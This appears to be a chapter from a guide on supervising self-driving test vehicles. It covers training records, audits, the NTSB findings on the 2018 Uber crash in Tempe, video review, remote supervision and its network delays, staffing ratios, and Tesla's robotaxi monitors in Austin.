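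A company doesn't have to repeat the whole training course after every update. If engineers only changed how the car stores its logs, a note is enough. If they changed when it brakes or how it chooses a gap in traffic, supervisors need to see the new behaviour on a track and repeat the staged faults that it affects. If they changed how a supervisor switches off the system, supervisors need to practise before the next public drive.

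California now collects the software version of each vehicle listed in a company's permit application and the date each supervisor finished training. Companies don't have to record which version each supervisor trained on, so a supervisor can have a valid certificate for a car that no longer behaves as the course described.

### What to put in the record

A useful training record lets someone else work out what the supervisor has practised, how well they did and whether the training still applies. These entries describe an imaginary supervisor.

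| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Software version trained on | 8.2; the car now runs 8.5 | Shows whether the training matches the car |
| Time since last refresher | 310 supervising hours, 11 weeks | Shows how long skills have gone without practice |
| Fault types practised | Late braking 12 times, steering drift twice, failure to give way never | Exposes gaps that a total would hide |
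| Warning given | 4 with an alert, 10 without | Separates prompted from unprompted takeovers |
| Time without a fault beforehand | 5 to 40 minutes | Shows whether anyone tested a long wait |
| Result of each attempt | Response time, time budget and whether the response was correct | Allows rescoring after an update |
| Scores over time | 20, 19 and 17 out of 20 | Can reveal a decline |
| Failed attempts and retraining | Failed once, retrained on steering | Stops a late pass from looking like a first-time pass |

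This supervisor has practised on a respectable number of faults, but nobody has tested them on a failure to give way or after more than 40 minutes of quiet driving. A file that said only "fault training complete" would not show either gap. The falling scores are a reason to test again, though three results could easily differ by that much by chance.

Companies should record failed attempts, because a weak supervisor has a better chance of passing if they can retake the test. In the worked test, a supervisor who misses 20% of faults has a 7% chance of passing on any one attempt, but about a 25% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. A company that keeps only the final certificate can't tell whether someone passed on the first attempt or the fourth.

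Training records should include both supervising hours and calendar time, because they measure different things. A supervisor returning from three months' leave may have forgotten how to recover from a skid, while one who spent those months watching a nearly perfect car may remember the manoeuvre well but no longer expect to need it.

### What an outside audit checks

Companies can ask an outsider to audit their training. In 2021 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Argo AI, a developer of self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium reports that the auditors compared Argo's procedures for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers with the consortium's best practice and J3018. They found that Argo met and in some cases exceeded these standards, and that its four-week course for test specialists complied with them.

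The audit is useful evidence that Argo had a proper training programme. But the standards that TÜV SÜD applied have no pass mark for catching failures, so a company can conform without showing what share of failures its supervisors catch. The published result doesn't include this figure for Argo.

An auditor could pick twenty supervisors at random and compare the software version listed in each person's file with the one in their car. The auditor could also ask for every failed test from the past year, and be suspicious if there were none. The most informative step would be to choose a few supervisors without notice, put them through staged faults on a schedule the company hasn't seen, and compare the results with the scores on file.

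## Reviewing the recordings: the 2018 Tempe crash

Supervisors usually know when they are taking a staged test, so a company has to find out from recordings what they do on ordinary shifts. Footage makes testing safer only if somebody acts on it, which takes six steps:

1. Record the supervisor, the road and the car's controls on a common clock.
2. Detect possible lapses, with software or by having people watch samples.
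3. Alert the supervisor, and perhaps someone outside the car, while the lapse is still going on.
4. Review the footage to decide whether it shows a lapse and what caused it.
5. Correct the cause, for example through coaching, more rest or a change to the car.
6. Check later recordings to see whether the correction worked.

The last step is easy to get wrong because companies tend to coach people after unusually bad weeks. Suppose a supervisor normally has about five long glances away from the road per week, and the company coaches her after a week with eleven. She will probably have fewer the next week even if the coaching did nothing. It is fairer to compare several weeks before the bad one with several weeks after it.

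In 2018 Uber's self-driving division filmed its operators (Uber's term for safety supervisors) but did very little with the recordings. A cabin camera recorded one operator repeatedly looking away from the road, and nobody acted on that footage before the car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg.

### The drive on Mill Avenue

Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the drive from the car's logs, its video and the operator's phone records for their report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

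On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding its record of her movement each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

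The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the system didn't alert her until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards that spot for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34% of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the nearly three minutes before impact, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

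The safety supervisor last looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked back up 5 seconds later. She began steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg at first, because the car was coming out of a curve and reached the straight part of the road only 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching it would have stopped in time, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

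### What her file contained

Before the crash, the operator's record looked good. She had completed three weeks of training, including a written test, a driving test and closed-course exercises with motorised dummies. Those exercises taught trainees to look out for people crossing away from a crosswalk. She had since completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

Nobody had reprimanded her, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The award criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a manager could judge without watching her supervise a car.

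| Measure | Evidence | Impression it gives on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Three weeks, with tests | Qualified |
| Experience | 73 automated runs of the route | Knows the road |
| Conduct | No reprimand, one award | Reliable |
| Drowsiness | No evidence of fatigue | Awake |
| Earlier prompted takeover | Took control 3 seconds after an alert | Responsive |
| Final takeover, timed from the alert | About 0.2 seconds | Extremely fast |
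| Final takeover, timed from the start of the straight | 3.9 seconds, with 1.9 available | Far too late |
| Gaze | Looking down 34% of the time | Not supervising |

The earlier takeover came about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system warned her that it was disengaging. Her phone was streaming a show at the time. She could evidently respond to an alert while the show played, so a good record of prompted takeovers wouldn't have revealed the problem.

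The final takeover would count as one of the fastest responses on record if it were timed from the alert, as California required in early reports. But the operator had looked up about a second before impact and was probably reacting to Herzberg, since 0.2 seconds is hardly enough time to hear an alert and turn the wheel.

Past crashes would have given Uber little warning either. Its test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, a test car struck a bent bollard sticking into its lane. That may have been a missed intervention, and the cabin video could have shown what the operator was doing. But that was one event in a year and a half, whereas the signs of inattention in Tempe appeared several times a minute.

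### When an alarm would have sounded

If the car had sounded an alarm whenever the operator looked away for three seconds, Euro NCAP's threshold for a long glance, it would have sounded during her last look down, three seconds before impact. How much that would have helped depends on the last moment she could have braked.

The NTSB estimates that moment at about 2 seconds before impact. This seems cautious, because it roughly equals the time to impact minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, and a braking car covers less ground in that time than one travelling at full speed. By the formula for the time budget, full braking could have begun as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact if the brakes reached full force at once.

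| Alarm | Sounds before impact | Time left, cautious deadline | Time left, latest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second glance limit | 4.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.9 s |
| Three-second glance limit | 3.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Volvo's collision warning | 2.5 s | 0.5 s | 1.4 s |
| Uber's own alert | 0.2 s | None | None |

With a three-second limit, the operator would have had one to two seconds to look up, find Herzberg in the dark and brake. She might have managed it, but the chime would have signaled only that she had looked away too long, not what was wrong on the road.

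The car came with Volvo's warning and automatic braking systems, but Uber's setup switched them off in automated mode. The two companies were concerned that the radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

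The alarm would probably have been most useful more than 23 minutes before the crash, when it would have sounded during the 26.5-second look. If it had also notified someone outside the car, that person would have had time to watch the clip, call the operator and end the drive. Without such a call, she might have ignored the alarm or learned to glance up just before it was due. Of the 23 glances in the last three minutes, 16 were too short to trigger it.

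### How Uber reviewed its video

Uber told investigators that managers spot-checked cabin video at random. But the checks were infrequent and usually happened only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the operator's video before the crash.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Because it kept records only of checks that found a violation, nobody can say how common phone use was. Eighteen violations would be one in every two checks if managers had made 36, but one in 200 if they had made 3,600. For the same reason, Uber couldn't show whether the nine retrained operators had stopped using their phones.

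Watching one random five-minute clip of each operator every week would have made a difference. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe and 16 supervisors, who managed the operators and didn't sit in the cars. The reviews would have taken about 21 hours a week, or 80 minutes per supervisor.

The operator switched to working alone in late October 2017, about 20 weeks before the crash. If she watched her phone on one shift in ten, and any clip from such a shift would show her looking down, 20 weekly checks would have had an 88% chance of catching her at least once. If she did it on one shift in fifty, the chance drops to 33%. Almost any five-minute clip from a drive like her last one would have shown her looking down.

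### One operator instead of two

When the operator began her training, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other used a laptop to note anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber switched to one operator per car, who did both jobs. It had fitted the cars with tablets that made the notes quicker to enter, and the switch allowed it to run more test vehicles.

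Removing the second operator also weakened the review of video. Uber relied largely on reports from colleagues to decide whose footage to watch, and the colleague in the next seat was the person most likely to see a phone. The cabin camera couldn't see the operator's phone in the console. A second operator might not have reported it, since Waymo found that people were reluctant to report someone they liked, but having another person in the car would at least have made it awkward to watch television.

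The tablet also gave operators a legitimate reason to look down, which makes gaze data harder to interpret. The operator told investigators that she was attending to the tablet just before the crash and had put her personal phone in her purse. The tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. The video showed her looking in roughly the direction of the tablet, so reviewers needed the log and the streaming records to check her account.

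In guidance issued in July 2018, Pennsylvania asked companies testing above 25 mph to use either two operators or one with enhanced training. According to the NTSB, all the developers testing there in late 2019 used two.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all public-road testing the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph and two people in each car. The person in the passenger seat now took the notes and also watched the road.

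A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also sent a report to the operator's supervisor, who watched the video and decided whether to act. The system therefore added lapse detection and alerts, and made review routine. Whether the chime would have helped in the last seconds before the Tempe crash depends on how long the system waited before sounding it. With a five-second threshold, it would have sounded at about the time the operator looked up anyway.

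After the crash, Uber also limited operators to 4 hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after 2. Previously, they could drive for up to 10 hours and had to take a break only after 4.5. The new limits were sensible, but they wouldn't have prevented this crash. It happened 39 minutes after the car reached public roads, and the operator had put her phone in the console before she set off.

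At the lower speed of 25 mph, a driver on the same stretch of straight road would have about 6 seconds to start braking, compared with just under 3 at 44 mph. Uber also left Volvo's warning and automatic braking switched on, and changed its own software to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

The NTSB was suitably cautious in concluding that adding a second operator and live monitoring "begins to address" the failures of oversight. To show that these changes worked, Uber would have needed to measure how often operators looked away before and after. It had cabin video from both periods, so it could have compared random samples.

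### Who was responsible

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

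The investigators treated the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. That may be right, since she could have learned from 73 runs that the car needed little help. But the show began streaming before the car reached a public road, so she had evidently decided beforehand not to watch the road continuously, rather than losing focus during an uneventful drive. Shorter shifts and more breaks reduce tiredness. To discourage such a decision, a company can make it likely that someone will notice the inattention.

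The NTSB doesn't decide legal liability, and the criminal cases ended very differently for the company and the operator. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019), from another Arizona county, reviewed the evidence because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. Its March 2019 letter found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Meyer (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona.

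Prosecutors originally charged the operator with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

A company that considered only the criminal verdict would conclude that it had employed the wrong person. It would then have no reason to ask why nobody had watched its recordings of her, or how many of her colleagues were behaving the same way.

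### Alerts, samples and triggers

A live alert can interrupt a lapse, but a company that has only alerts may never learn that one supervisor sets off the chime forty times a shift. Reviewing recordings later can show why a lapse happened and whether it is a habit, though without alerts the company may not learn of the lapse until the day after it caused a crash.

The company also has to decide which alerts should reach someone outside the car. If every three-second glance triggers a call, staff will be busy with supervisors who were only checking a side street, and may become slow to answer. The company could instead set a higher threshold, such as one look away of more than 10 seconds or three alarms within five minutes. The 26.5-second look in Tempe would have met the first condition.

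A trigger, such as a long glance or a late takeover, directs reviewers to the footage most likely to contain a lapse. But triggers catch only what the company thought to look for, and they can't show how common lapses are. A random sample can give an unbiased estimate of that, though it may miss rare lapses. Uber instead waited for complaints before reviewing footage, so a review depended on someone seeing a lapse and being willing to report it.

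Companies should record results from random and triggered clips separately. Suppose reviewers find lapses in 3 of 100 random clips and 60 of 100 triggered clips. The lapse rate across all clips is about 3%, based on the random sample, but combining the samples would give 31.5%. If the company later lowered its trigger threshold and added more harmless clips, the combined rate would fall even if supervisors had not become more attentive.

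### Discipline and self-reports

Uber asked operators to report their own violations, but its rules made using a phone at the wheel a critical offence, punishable by dismissal. Even an operator who regretted looking at a message had a strong reason not to report it. Uber didn't apply the penalty consistently, since it retrained half of the operators it caught. The threat of dismissal could therefore discourage operators from reporting themselves, while its inconsistent use meant some might still risk breaking the rule.

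Uber was more lenient about fatigue. The month before the crash, it reminded supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined. That makes sense, because nobody can choose not to be tired. A company can extend the same protection to other involuntary lapses, such as daydreaming, and punish only deliberate ones, such as streaming a show. A company that responded to streaming only with coaching would be putting the public at risk.

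To encourage supervisors to admit mistakes, the company might promise coaching to anyone who reports a brief lapse before reviewers find it. It can then test whether supervisors trust the promise by comparing their reports with the footage. Suppose reviewers find 40 brief lapses in one month's random sample, of which supervisors had reported 4. After the promise, reviewers find 30 in a sample of the same size, of which supervisors had reported 15. The share reported has risen from 10% to 50% and lapses have fallen, but a manager who counted only the reports would think that lapses had nearly quadrupled.

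After the crash, Uber described its new cameras as a coaching tool. It also introduced a way for any employee to raise a concern and ask for testing to stop. Both could help, but supervisors will probably judge them by what happens to the first few people who raise a concern or appear in a report.

### Privacy

Constant filming is easier to justify if the company limits what it keeps and who sees it. It could keep flagged clips and a random sample, and delete the rest of the cabin video after, say, 90 days. It would have to finish any search for missed interventions before then, and keep footage of a crash or near miss for longer. The company can also restrict viewing to trained reviewers, rule out uses unrelated to safety, and let supervisors see and dispute any clip used against them.

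More intrusive cameras don't always add much. In Tempe, a camera aimed at the console would have shown the operator's phone, but such a camera also films whatever supervisors have in their laps and bags. Uber's existing camera showed the operator looking down for a third of the drive, which was reason enough to ask her what she was looking at.

### Injuries to the people in the car

Test vehicles can also hurt the people who supervise them. In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch published an investigation based on data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) summarises its finding that sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025. One driver needed 175 days off work after a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path.

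In another case, a steering wheel turned rapidly while a Waymo car was reversing, caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Uber required its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel so they could take over quickly. A company that enforces such a rule should check where a fast-moving wheel could trap a hand, and consider that a supervisor who keeps their hands further away may have a good reason.

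BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, which also draws on TechCrunch, adds that 11 of the injuries in 2025 came from Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo. When a contractor employs the supervisors and the developer owns the cars, the injury reports and the recordings may end up with different companies. Somebody has to match the two, because an injury marks a moment when the car did something violent and the supervisor may have been unable to respond.

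The counts can't show whether the work is becoming more dangerous without the number of hours or miles driven. They do show a tradeoff in letting the software brake on its own. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 their cars were still braking hard for things that weren't there. Uber held back its software's emergency braking to avoid such false alarms, and so relied on an operator who was looking at her phone. A developer that lets the software brake freely depends less on its supervisors' attention, but more of them may get hurt until it reduces the false alarms.

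## Supervisors outside the driver's seat

The measurements described so far assume that the supervisor has a steering wheel and pedals. Some companies instead put the supervisor in the passenger seat, in a car behind, or at a desk miles away. Results from the driver's seat don't apply to these positions, because the supervisor has fewer controls, perceives less and may have to act through a network.

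### Three other places to sit

| Position | Controls | What the person perceives | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger seat | Usually a stop button; pedals only if the company fits a second set | Nearly everything a driver would see, hear and feel | The time the car takes to act on the button |
| Following car | At most a radio and a remote stop | The back of the test car, and little of the road ahead of it | Radio delay, plus the time before a problem is visible from behind |
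| Remote desk | Anything from a stop button to full driving controls | What the cameras and microphones pick up, but no motion | Video delay, command delay and lost connections |

**Passenger seat.** A stop button's usefulness depends on how hard it makes the car brake. In the van example, hard braking left the supervisor two seconds to act. If the button slows the car at only 3 metres per second squared, stopping takes 30 of the 40 metres available and the supervisor has about three-quarters of a second. The button is also little use when the car drifts towards another lane and needs to be steered back. A company should score these steering failures separately, because a miss may be due more to the seat than to the supervisor. The company also has to redraw its gaze map, since the mirrors are angled for the driver's seat.

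A supervisor in a following car may be unable to see a van ahead of the test car, so the first sign of trouble is that the test car's brake lights stay off. If a traffic light separates the two cars, supervision can stop until the second one catches up. The company should record the share of driving time when the supervisor had both a clear view and a working radio.

Koopman points out that a remote supervisor may miss a siren, a burst tyre or an unusual vibration. The supervisor's attention is easier to record, because an eye tracker can show which part of the picture they looked at, but the tracker can't cover anything outside the cameras' view.

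A remote desk also makes realistic surprise tests possible. A company can switch a supervisor to a recorded drive that contains a failure, without telling them, while a colleague takes over the real car. The test looks like ordinary work and, unlike a fault planted in a moving car, endangers nobody on the road.

### Adding the network to the response time

A remote supervisor sees the road slightly late, and the car receives their command slightly late:

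*response latency = video delay + supervisor's response + command delay*

Video delay covers the time taken to capture, compress, send and display the picture. The log at the desk usually records only the supervisor's reaction time, from when the hazard appears on the screen to when they press the brake. To get the total delay, the company has to measure on the car's own clock, from the first camera frame that shows the failure to the moment the command takes effect.

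Here is the van example again, at 30 mph, with a supervisor who always responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard. The network delays are invented.

| | Driver's seat | Remote, good connection | Remote, poor connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video delay | 0 | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Supervisor's response | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Command delay | 0 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| Total | 1.5 s | 1.8 s | 2.2 s |
| Result | Stops 7 m short | Stops 3 m short | Hits the van at 13 mph |

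The supervisor performs equally well in all three columns. As with response times, the company should report the slowest network delays as well as the average, and check whether the slowest ones occur in particular places.

If the connection drops altogether, the car is usually designed to stop by itself after some period without contact. If it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it has to start braking within three-quarters of a second to avoid the van. A shorter period is safer here, but it makes the car stop in traffic every time the signal drops briefly, and another vehicle may then hit it from behind.

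Lost connections also raise the missed share. If *q* is the share of hazardous failures that occur while the connection is down, and *m* is the share that the supervisor misses when it works, then

*missed share = q + (1 − q) × m*

This assumes that the car doesn't recover on its own. With *m* at 2% and *q* at 0.5%, the missed share is about 2.5%. Companies can reduce *q* by using two mobile networks, but Koopman warns that two providers may share a tower or a cable. If each network is down 1% of the time and their outages are unrelated, both are down 0.01% of the time. If half of each network's outages come from a shared tower, both are down about 0.5% of the time.

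### Watching the car or waiting for its call

A remote supervisor in the full sense continuously watches one car for mistakes. Many remote staff instead wait until a car sends a request for help, for example because its software can't determine whether a worker at a building site is waving it through.

Koopman objects to treating the second arrangement as supervision. The hardest task for an automated driving system may be recognising that it is in a dangerous situation it can't interpret, and machine-learning software often assigns high confidence to wrong outputs. A test that relies on the car to call for help therefore assumes an ability that the test is supposed to check. Koopman would treat such a test as unsupervised, so the car must be able to stop safely on its own before it requests help.

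Answering a car's calls promptly doesn't help if the car carries on instead of waiting for advice, as a crash in San Francisco in October 2023 showed. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

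Waymo says its remote staff don't drive. It told a US senator in February 2026 that it had never used remote driving, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. Its staff might tell a car that it may cross a double yellow line to get around an obstacle, as ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* explains, but the software can reject the suggestion. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stuck car at up to 2 mph, which it says it has used only in training.

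This answers Koopman if the cars can reach safety without help. Evidence for that has to come from how the cars behave, not from how quickly staff answer calls. According to press reports cited by Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Cruise's staff answered 98% of requests within three seconds, and its cars needed remote help every 2.5 to 5 miles. Neither figure includes calls that a car should have made but didn't. A company has to search its recordings for those, as it does for missed interventions, and it should also check how often its staff gave the wrong advice.

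### How California classifies them

The California DMV requires a test driver to be in the driver's seat, which it defines as any position inside the vehicle from which a person can perform the whole driving task. A monitor who has only a stop button doesn't meet this requirement, so a company that relies on such a monitor needs a permit for driverless testing.

The rules divide people outside the vehicle into remote drivers, who steer or brake in real time, and remote assistants, who give advice or tell the car to bring itself to a safe stop. Two people could therefore watch the same video for the same mistakes but fall into different categories because one has a brake pedal and the other has a stop button. The company must describe how it will limit fatigue among remote drivers, but the section on assistants has no such requirement. Fatigue affects people's ability to notice mistakes as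 well as their driving, so the company should measure it in both groups.

Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour period, and the California State Assembly notes that remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no limit. Both rules allow far longer stints than the 30 minutes to two hours discussed for people inside the car. The rules also accept foreign driving licences, so a remote driver can work from another country. From July 2028, a later law, SB 1246, will require remote drivers to live in the United States and hold a US licence, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026).

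For driverless tests, companies must also explain how they monitor the connection and what happens if it degrades or fails. The connection also matters in Britain, where a trial is legal only if an operator is ready, able and willing to take control, because an operator whose video has frozen is not able to do so.

### One person, several cars

Remote supervision saves little on wages if every car needs its own supervisor, so companies have a strong reason to assign several cars to each supervisor. They then need to measure how much attention each car gets.

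A supervisor who watches four screens in turn, for three seconds each, leaves every car unwatched for nine seconds at a time. If a car fails at a random moment and leaves two seconds to act, there is only a one in four chance that the supervisor is looking at its screen when it fails. This supervisor could still get a perfect eye-tracking score, because they never look away from the screens. The company should record the longest gap between looks at each car and compare it with the time budget.

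The alternative is to assign a supervisor only when a car enters a situation that needs one. Hickert and colleagues estimated how many supervisors this would take for cars merging onto motorways. They used traffic counts from 1 August 2018 to simulate a day on the interstates of three Californian counties, with 1,097 merge points. A merging car got a supervisor only if it and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within five seconds at full acceleration.

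In Los Angeles County, with a quarter of all vehicles automated, the busiest moment required 32 supervisors, compared with 5,067 if every automated car had its own. When the cars shared their plans and moved over for each other, the peak fell to 25. Across all three counties, cooperative cars needed over 99% fewer supervisors than they would with one per car.

These savings depend on the supervisor having nothing to do between merges. The study assumes that the cars can handle tasks such as keeping in lane without supervision, but a company testing a prototype can't take that for granted. The study also leaves out breaks and the time people need between tasks. The five-second horizon is based partly on a review in which more than 80% of average takeover times were under five seconds, but in the rest even the average was five seconds or more. Hickert and colleagues argue that supervisors would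 usually have more time, because vehicles rarely accelerate as hard as they can.

Staffing for the busiest moment of one past day doesn't guarantee that someone will be free tomorrow. For that, the study uses a standard formula from queuing theory. If *a* is the average number of cars that need attention at once, and there are *k* supervisors, then

*chance that everyone is busy = (aᵏ ÷ k!) ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aᵏ ÷ k!)*

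Here *a* is the number of new demands per second multiplied by the average length of a demand in seconds. (The paper defines one term in its estimate as the average time per task where the formula needs the inverse, so its headcounts are safer to rely on than its reliability figures.)

Suppose each car needs attention 2% of the time, and there are ten cars per supervisor:

| Cars | Supervisors | Chance that everyone is busy |
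|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 17% |
| 20 | 2 | 5% |
| 40 | 4 | 0.8% |

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) proposed the number of cars per supervisor as a measure of how well supervision scales. That number is the same in every row, but the risk that a car gets no help differs by a factor of more than 20. A company that reports only cars per supervisor leaves out the figure that matters for safety.

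The formula also assumes that demands arrive independently. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across the city, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. These stops were not imminent crashes, but a faulty software update could produce dangerous demands just as suddenly. A company should test its staffing against a day when many cars fail at once.

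### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) describes about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front. At first these observers sat in the passenger seat.

In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced rides with no monitor in the car. Hurd (2026) reports in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* that the monitors had moved to cars following behind, but BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* says nobody had officially confirmed what the second car was for. It adds that the taxis reportedly ignore a passenger who pulls on the steering wheel. If so, nobody inside could have steered away from a hazard, and it is unclear whether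 anyone outside could have stopped the car.

The Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised by August 2026, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). In September Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified it, according to *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

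Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but for months Tesla had the descriptions of its crashes redacted. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) reports that the agency released descriptions of all 17 crashes recorded by then in May 2026. The total has since reached 43, with a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

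The reports can't show how well the monitors did their job. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, cites an estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles up to January, when most cars still carried a monitor. That rate measures the software and the monitors together, so it could result from good software with inattentive monitors or poor software with excellent ones. The reports also leave out every crash a monitor prevented and every mistake that ended harmlessly.

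In five of Tesla's crashes, a remote operator had taken control. One drove into a metal fence at 8 mph and another into a construction barrier at 9 mph. A third hit a tree stump in Houston, where Tesla was running only three cars, according to Electrek (2026). Five crashes would be alarming in 50 remote takeovers and much less so in 5,000, but Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators take over.

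A monitor was also on board during the July 2025 crash into the fence. The car wouldn't move, the monitor asked for help, and the remote operator drove it over a kerb. O'Kane writes that the monitor was behind the wheel, although Tesla's monitors then generally sat on the passenger side. The position matters because a monitor with a brake pedal might have prevented the crash, as hard braking stops a car from 8 mph in about a metre. With a stop button, the result would have depended on how the car responded. A monitor may also hesitate to overrule a colleague they have just asked for help, so a company should practise this situation and decide beforehand who has the final say.

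Some of the most useful evidence is still not public. Tesla also tests Cybercabs that have steering wheels and human test drivers, and AutoGuide lists four crashes involving them in September 2026, including one at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. Because the drivers had full controls, descriptions of these crashes could show whether they responded late, wrongly or not at all, but Tesla redacted all four.

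In October 2026 Tesla reported more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January without an injury, leaving out the miles driven with monitors. To show what the monitors contributed, Tesla would have to publish crashes and miles for cars with and without them, and the number of interventions. Even then, the comparison would be fair only if both groups drove on similar roads with the same software. If Tesla removed monitors first where its cars already drove well, the driverless cars could have the better record even though monitors prevented crashes elsewhere.
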